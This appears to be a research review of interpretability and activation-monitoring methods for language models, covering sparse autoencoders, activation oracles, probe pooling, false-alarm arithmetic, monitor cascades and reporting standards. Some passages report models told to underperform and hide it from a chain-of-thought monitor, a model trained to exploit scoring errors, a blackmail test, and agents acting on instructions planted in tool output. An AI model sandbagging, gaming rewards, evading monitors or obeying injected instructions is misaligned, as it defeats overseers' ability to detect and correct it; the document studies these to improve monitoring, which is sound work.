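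A probe may fail to predict a model's output even when the prompt already determines it. In the rhyme study's probing experiments, the models always picked the most probable token, so the prompt determined every later word. Probes on ordinary text still failed to predict eight tokens ahead, presumably because the models hadn't yet computed what they would write.

A weak result partway through a run could therefore mean that pooling lost the signal, that the model hasn't computed the outcome, or that the outcome still depends on chance. Restarting the run many times from the point where the probe reads the activations would help separate these explanations. If half the continuations from turn five succeed, no probe at turn five can predict which ones will, whatever its pooling rule. If nearly all of them succeed, chance doesn't explain the probe's failure, and a better readout is worth looking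 for.

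## What do tools that explain single activations leave out?

A probe can only find what its labels describe. Other tools are designed to explain whatever an activation contains, either by breaking it into simpler parts or by describing it in words. Most handle one token at a time, so they can miss a pattern that exists only across many tokens, even though they don't average activations.

### Sparse autoencoders treat each token separately

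A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, called features. It has many more features than the activation has coordinates, and it gives most of them a weight of zero at any one token. For instance, one feature might have a positive weight only where a text mentions a living room.

With D for the matrix of features and z_t for their weights at token t, training minimises

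$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lVert x_t - Dz_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\right)$$

The first term measures the error, and the second penalises using many features. Each term of the sum involves a single token, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data wouldn't change the total.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this objective contains an assumption about language. In Bayesian terms, a penalty of λR(z) corresponds to a prior probability for z proportional to e^(−λR(z)). Adding the penalties over tokens then means multiplying the probabilities:

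$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Probabilities multiply like this only if the features at different tokens are independent. The prior is also the same at every position, which implies that about as many features are active at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth.

Real activations don't fit these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which activations vary at each position, and found that it grew steadily through the text. It hardly changed in surrogate data whose statistics don't depend on position. The activations of the previous 500 tokens also explained up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. If the variance were spread evenly across the model's 2,304 coordinates, any 500 directions would explain only about 22%.

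Assuming that tokens are independent does less harm than it might seem to, because this is only a prior, and the features an SAE finds can still be correlated across tokens. Attention has already put context into each activation, so a feature for legal language can stay active for hundreds of tokens. But the SAE can't use neighbouring tokens to decide which features are present in an activation.

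The harm is clearest when an SAE can use only a few features per token. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many directions as the SAE has active features, the SAE must give different codes to some activations that lie close together. A gradual change over time can then look like a series of sudden switches.

### A predictable part and a new part

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation in two:

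$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},t} + x_{\text{new},t}$$

An attention layer predicts part of each activation as a weighted average of the codes of earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder, which is the only part that has to be sparse. The researchers trained this method and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. The new method and the best SAE both explained 79% of the variance on web text, so any advantage of the new method must come from how it arranges the information.

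The researchers compared the arrangements by separating the slow changes in a text's activations from the fast ones and scoring each code from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled them.

| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

SAEs therefore favour fast changes but still contain a fair amount of slow structure.

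In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes differed a lot even within an event. In conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. They also followed a smooth path, scoring about 2 on a measure of winding, compared with 25 to 30 for the SAEs.

Much of this smoothness probably follows from the method's design, because a weighted average of earlier tokens tends to change slowly, as a running average does. A running average of SAE features would therefore have been a fairer comparison than the raw features. The term "predictable" is also too strong, because the weights in the average depend on the current activation.

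Another experiment compared sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, with controls such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both kinds of sentence for the predictable codes, but not for the SAEs. Lubana and colleagues think the predictable part reflects the correct grammar, but a code that mostly ignored individual words would give the same result.

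Their best evidence comes from a pattern that exists only over time. The model read a random walk through a small graph whose nodes had everyday names such as "apple" and "car". The words don't reveal which nodes are neighbours, so the model has to infer this from the order of the words. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable codes reproduced the graph clearly, while SAE codes did so only partly. Editing the last token's activation with the predictable codes also changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine nodes. The other codes didn't allow this at all.

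But the same kind of projection also shows the graph in the raw activations. The experiment shows that an SAE can scatter information about order that single activations already contain, but it doesn't show that finding this information requires looking across tokens. None of these experiments involved predicting an action such as a refusal. The method also worked less well in a deep layer of a Llama model, where the new part dominated, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers.

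### SAE features as inputs to probes

A probe on SAE features might need less data than one on raw activations if a single feature already corresponds to the property of interest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using activations from Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose weights at the last token differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on them.

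They then imagined a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With ample data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. They also often generalised worse. A feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French translations of them.

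Pooling improved the SAE probes' results, but more than half of the apparent gain came from reading more tokens, which doesn't require an SAE. When a probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, it beat the ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes on the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods included attention probes, which also read the whole text. The paper mentions 60 datasets for this test, though the percentages match 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46. With either total, the results depend on a small number of datasets.

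Tillman and Mossing (2025) got better results for SAEs at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE features beat a plain probe on the last token, except on sentiment with little training data. In that case, last-token SAE features did better than pooled ones, probably because the last token held most of the signal and the other tokens added noise.

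Averaging the activations after scaling each to the same length did much worse than using the last token. Max pooling of raw coordinates didn't help in either study. A high weight on an SAE feature usually means something specific is present at that token, while a single coordinate of the residual stream has no such meaning.

Tillman and Mossing didn't compare their SAE probes with an attention probe, which removed much of the SAE probes' lead in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. The SAE probes also transferred worse than the plain probe to new kinds of text in two of four cases. They also tried an approach that needed less training data, in which they added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token of the longer prompt. The question presumably makes the model itself pool the relevant information at the end of the prompt.

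SAEs also showed no clear advantage in the later shutdown tests by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, where plain linear probes were among the best methods too.

### Tools that put activations into words

In 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher inserts the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, what secret word the model is hiding. The input can be a single activation or the activations from a whole prompt, so an oracle could in principle detect a pattern over time.

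The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks that involved uncovering what a model had learned in fine-tuning. But a correct answer doesn't have to come from the activations. Anthropic warns that an oracle may combine clues into a conclusion the original model never reached, or make a plausible guess.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes several tests of activation oracles, mostly on Qwen 3 32B. In one, the model had to solve arithmetic problems without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to name the number the model was about to output. The oracle kept giving answers such as 10 and 12, whether the correct result was 138 or −8,369, and it failed even on 1 + 1. The correct number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but the researchers didn't check this rigorously. They also didn't show that the number could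 be read from the activations, though for 1 + 1 it very probably could.

In another test, the model worked on a puzzle that was either complete or lacked a necessary fact. The researchers examined tokens that were identical in both versions, so only the earlier context differed. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. A probe trained on the same activations could have shown whether the oracle failed to detect the difference or the activations at those few tokens didn't contain it.

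On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle detected censorship at least as often without any activations as with them, so its own knowledge was enough. But it did respond to activations when the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle mentioned the sea and adventure, while a language model that read the steered model's output detected no change.

In the test that came closest to looking for a pattern over time, the oracle received all the activations of a reply and had to judge whether the user's stated preference had influenced the reply. Its AUROC was 0.60, which is indistinguishable from guessing with only 20 prompts.

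*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to train models to write such descriptions without questions. One language model receives a single activation and describes it. A second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the final versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

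This is stronger evidence than an oracle's correct answer, because the second model gets all its information about a particular activation from the description. Most of that information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code between the two models, because paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly less accurate.

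The researchers also changed the model's output by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation outright had no effect. One explanation they offer is that the plan is spread over several tokens, in which case the description of the line break covers only part of it.

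The descriptions may also be mostly about the text. Before the main training, the researchers trained the two models on summaries of the preceding text, and this step alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance. After the main training, the descriptions still contain many false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

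The same researchers had an AI agent investigate a model trained in an earlier study to exploit known errors in how its answers were scored. Natural language autoencoders helped the agent find this motive, but SAE features showed only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and not the motive that connected them.

### A hundred neurons can control a verb

These failures might suggest that single units reveal little, but some behaviours depend on surprisingly few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, it should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated each neuron's influence on this choice, kept the most influential neurons and replaced the values of all the others with averages over the dataset.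 They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb with only the selected neurons kept, with none kept and in the full model. A value of 1 means that the selected neurons reproduce the full preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results, out of some 460,000 in the model.

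Changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 examples, which were questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" At least for these tasks, a readout doesn't need a subtle pattern across thousands of units.

The test kept the 100 neurons together, so it doesn't rule out synergy among them. It also used four simple sentence templates and a choice between two verb forms, a task very different from deciding whether to refuse a request.

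The result doesn't support averaging over tokens either. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two separate items, so their circuits specify which neurons matter and at which tokens. The count also leaves out the attention heads that move information between tokens. If a few neurons matter at only a few tokens of a long text, averaging over all the tokens dilutes their signal.

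### From single tokens to a pattern over time

How much one activation can explain depends on how far ahead the action is. The last layer's activation at the latest token determines the probabilities of the next token, so a complete explanation of that activation would cover everything that affects the next token. For later tokens, the model also uses what it computed at earlier positions. In *Where's the Plan?*, the Qwen and Llama models got the rhyme from the rhyme word's position, although a probe could also read it at the line break. A perfect description of the activation at the line break would have included the rhyme without showing that the models got it from the earlier position.

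A description or a list of features can show a trace of something at one token, but finding out when it appeared and whether it is growing requires comparing tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for five conversations in which early versions of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in another language. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language as the text went on. Mentions of the language the model would answer in appeared well before the answer, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

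This looks like a useful warning, but all five conversations contained a switch, so the counts can't show how often the same trace appears without one. They also don't show that the timing of the mentions matters, since their total number might predict a switch equally well. One could test this by shuffling the descriptions within each text, as one can shuffle activations.

Describing every token of a long text is impractical, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. To find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. This is max pooling over a sample. If a share p of the tokens carries the signal, the chance of finding it is

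$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

or 92% if p is 5%, but only 18% if the signal is at 20 tokens out of 5,000.

In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, this method detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. The researchers attributed this to the small sample, since the written remarks took up only a small part of each response. But suspicion was also missing from the descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks, so a larger sample might not have helped.

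## What does this mean for monitoring a model in use?

A monitor in use may have to score every token of every conversation, so the computation it needs per token matters. A linear probe needs about one multiplication and one addition for each coordinate it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 coordinates per layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues report that their high-stakes probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

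Developers also monitor reasoning models by having another model read the chain of thought, but this has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning detected nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

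Astra also needs less written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in its training data. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would extend this technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

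Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. In ordinary tests, the decline was mainly due to shorter, less informative reasoning, and most of the decline disappeared when Astra wrote more. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better, and in one sabotage test the most sensitive of them missed almost nothing. OpenAI concludes that developers need methods that go beyond the chain of thought, which is a good reason to try probes but not evidence that they work.

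### False alarms add up over a conversation

Suppose a monitor scores a text in windows and raises an alarm if any window passes a threshold. If each window of a harmless text has a chance p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n windows is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For p = 0.1%, this is 1% for 10 windows and 63% for 1,000.

Real windows are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on the chance of at least one alarm that hold for any kind of dependence. If each of n windows has a chance p of raising an alarm, the overall chance is at least p and at most np, or 100% if np is larger. With 1,000 windows and a p of 0.1%, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, so a developer has to measure it by counting alarms on whole conversations.

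A stricter threshold solves the problem but makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the window scores of harmless text follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a harmful passage raises the score of one window by 4. To keep false alarms at 1% per conversation, the threshold must be about 3.1 for 10 windows and 4.3 for 1,000. The harmful window exceeds the first threshold 82% of the time and the second only 40% of the time. So a rule that flags brief signals also becomes less sensitive in long texts, though it loses less sensitivity than an average does.

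A single threshold for all lengths can raise few false alarms overall but many on long conversations. If 99% of conversations have 10 windows and 1% have 1,000, a threshold with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per window raises false alarms on 1.6% of all conversations, but on 63% of the long ones. The developer can instead group harmless conversations by length, take the highest score in each conversation, and set a threshold for each group that only 1% of the group's highest scores exceed.

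The final length of a conversation is unknown while the model is still writing. The monitor can raise its threshold as the text grows, to keep the total number of false alarms within a set limit. A late signal then has to be stronger than an early one to trigger an alarm, which is a drawback if the harmful action usually comes at the end of a long task.

Another approach requires more evidence before raising an alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that a few technical terms in harmless discussions of biology often caused probes to raise false alarms. During training, they scored each text by the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long, and penalised uneven scores in harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they report a gain in detection of about 36% over strong probes that also work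 while the model writes.

Their rule requires less agreement than it seems to, because neighbouring windows overlap. One token with an extreme score raises 16 windows, which could fill all eight places. The penalty probably helps to prevent this. He and colleagues used the rule only in training and switched to a moving average for monitoring, so the gain must come from better weights.

### Rare harm and the limits of AUROC

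Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it detects 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

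For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it compares harmful and harmless cases in pairs, however rare harm is. It also doesn't show how false alarms add up over a long conversation if the test scores single windows or short texts. And it averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. Suppose one monitor gives 10% of harmless conversations a higher score than any harmful one, but ranks all the others correctly. Another ranks 80% of harmful conversations above every harmless one, but can't distinguish the remaining 20% from harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detects no harmful conversations and the second detects at least 80% of them.

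Gao found an example much like the first using AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. A tool returns text with a planted instruction, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. Gao then counted ten attempts at the same task as one case and set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases. The probe detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 8%.

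Two other results show that a higher AUROC doesn't always mean better detection. Monitors that combined activations with the visible text had a higher AUROC for high-stakes conversations (0.957) than for future refusals (0.935). But at thresholds meant for 5% false alarms, they detected only 64% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 72% of the refusals.

The threshold itself may not hold on new data. In the AgentDojo test, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%. One cause can be a lack of harmless examples for setting them. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases, then 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most α requires

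$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 33,000 for the 0.009% in the example above. A thousand windows from one conversation count as one case here. The cases also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will see, and collecting more of them doesn't guarantee that.

Updates to the model can make a threshold outdated too. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts, then replaced the model under the probe with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across those 11 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore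 the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts pass the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim could bring the rate back to its target by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold, which needs no new labels.

### What can a probe compute while the model writes?

A monitor that has to stop an action needs a score before the text is finished. Most pooling rules can provide one without storing old activations. A running mean needs only the previous mean and the number of tokens, and a running maximum needs only the highest score so far.

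Attention pooling looks harder, because every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that two numbers per head are enough. Let a be the new token's attention score and v its value, and let Z be the sum of e^a over all tokens so far. The head's output A then changes as follows:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z + e^{a}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A + \frac{e^{a}}{Z_{\text{new}}}\,(v - A)$$

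If three tokens each have a weight of 1 and a value of 0, Z is 3 and A is 0. A fourth token with a weight of 7 and a value of 5 raises Z to 10 and A to 7/10 × 5 = 3.5, exactly the weighted average of the four values.

A covariance probe can also run this way because it averages products over tokens. The monitor can update each average separately. The table shows what the monitor would store for one conversation at one layer with 4,096 coordinates.

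| Pooling rule | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Running mean | 2 |
| Running maximum | 1 per head |
| Exponential moving average | 1 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | up to 16 |
| Attention | 2 per head |
| Covariance, after reducing activations to 64 numbers | 4,096 |
| Covariance of all coordinates | about 8.4 million |

At four bytes per number, the full covariance takes about 34 megabytes per conversation, or 34 gigabytes for a thousand simultaneous conversations, which is too much memory in practice. The reduced version takes only 16 kilobytes per conversation. It needs about 528,000 multiplications per token, far fewer than a small language model needs.

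A probe trained on whole texts may give misleading scores on unfinished ones, so a running score isn't necessarily a good warning. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two exchanges that start with the same harmless text, but only one later becomes harmful. If training applies each exchange's final label to every token, the probe learns to give the harmless opening a 50% chance of harm.

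Their solution is to average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position in the training loss in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is a constant set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. A low score on the harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, but a confident alarm on a harmless text adds a lot. This suits a monitor for harmful content, but it could be a disadvantage for predicting actions, because an early sign of the action may lie in the opening that this method trains the probe to score as harmless.

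### Probes as a first filter

Developers can tolerate many false alarms from a probe if the alarm only triggers a second check. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores all traffic and passes some of it to a monitor that uses more.

The Gemini cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. On the researchers' weighted measure, the error was 2.64% for their selected probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash did better than either. The researchers also report that a cascade did better than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures must describe different settings, since sending 8% of prompts of average length to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much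 as sending all of them.

Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error, presumably because Flash was less reliable than the probe on cases where the probe's score was extreme. But most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The cascade also judges only the user's prompt, and the researchers didn't test whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

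Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ monitors the response as well, checking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the language model's at 45%. Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

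| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One language model reading each exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Smaller language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the second, but newer models and better engineering account for some of that. The eightfold reduction from the third system is a better guide to what the probe contributes. The probe didn't reduce refusals, which were slightly more common in the last system than in the second and third. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% from an earlier publication, but the previous generation's rate in the table is only 0.073%.

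The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, and a system caught every harmful exchange while refusing 0.05% of traffic, only a fifth of its refusals would be correct. Published figures for misses are less informative. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems, but one case is too few to show that the system is better than the others. Nobody has yet shown that any probe, even one with richer pooling, can withstand determined adversaries.

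Both cascades detect harmful content, which a second model can confirm by reading the text. A probe that predicts an action would be most useful when the text doesn't yet show what the model will do. A second model that reads the same text may then give it a low score and pull the combined score below the threshold. A better second stage might delay the action until someone has reviewed it, or restart the monitored model several times from the same point and count how often the action follows.

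### What should a developer report?

Before claiming that a probe warns of an action, a developer should report its lead time, meaning how many tokens, steps or seconds pass between the alarm and the action. The developer should also report the detection rate at that lead time, because it may fall steeply as the lead time grows. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the AUROC fell steeply when the task changed from predicting a leak in the current call to predicting one within two rounds. An alarm just before a tool call may leave time to block the call automatically but not to ask a person. The developer should also test a monitor that reads only the text up to the same moment, since an alarm adds little if the model has already written what it is about to do. Tests by Fomin and colleagues showed that, without such measurements, a probe can look much better than it is.

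The report should give false alarms per unit of traffic, such as per thousand conversations or per day of an agent's work, and separately for short and long conversations. A developer who expects 1 harmful case in 10,000 can then work out how many alarms reviewers would have to read for each real one. The report should also state how many independent harmless conversations were used to set the threshold. The developer should repeat the measurement after every update to the model.

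The results should also cover tasks not used to train the probe or set its threshold, with the threshold unchanged. An AUROC on new tasks is not enough, because the probe can still rank cases well when its threshold no longer works. For agents that attempt the same task several times, the developer should compare safe and unsafe attempts at that task, or the probe may only be detecting which tasks tend to go wrong. Gao audited four sets of results against similar requirements, and none qualified as a valid alarm. In one set, from a benchmark of web tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, and certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate requires at least 29.
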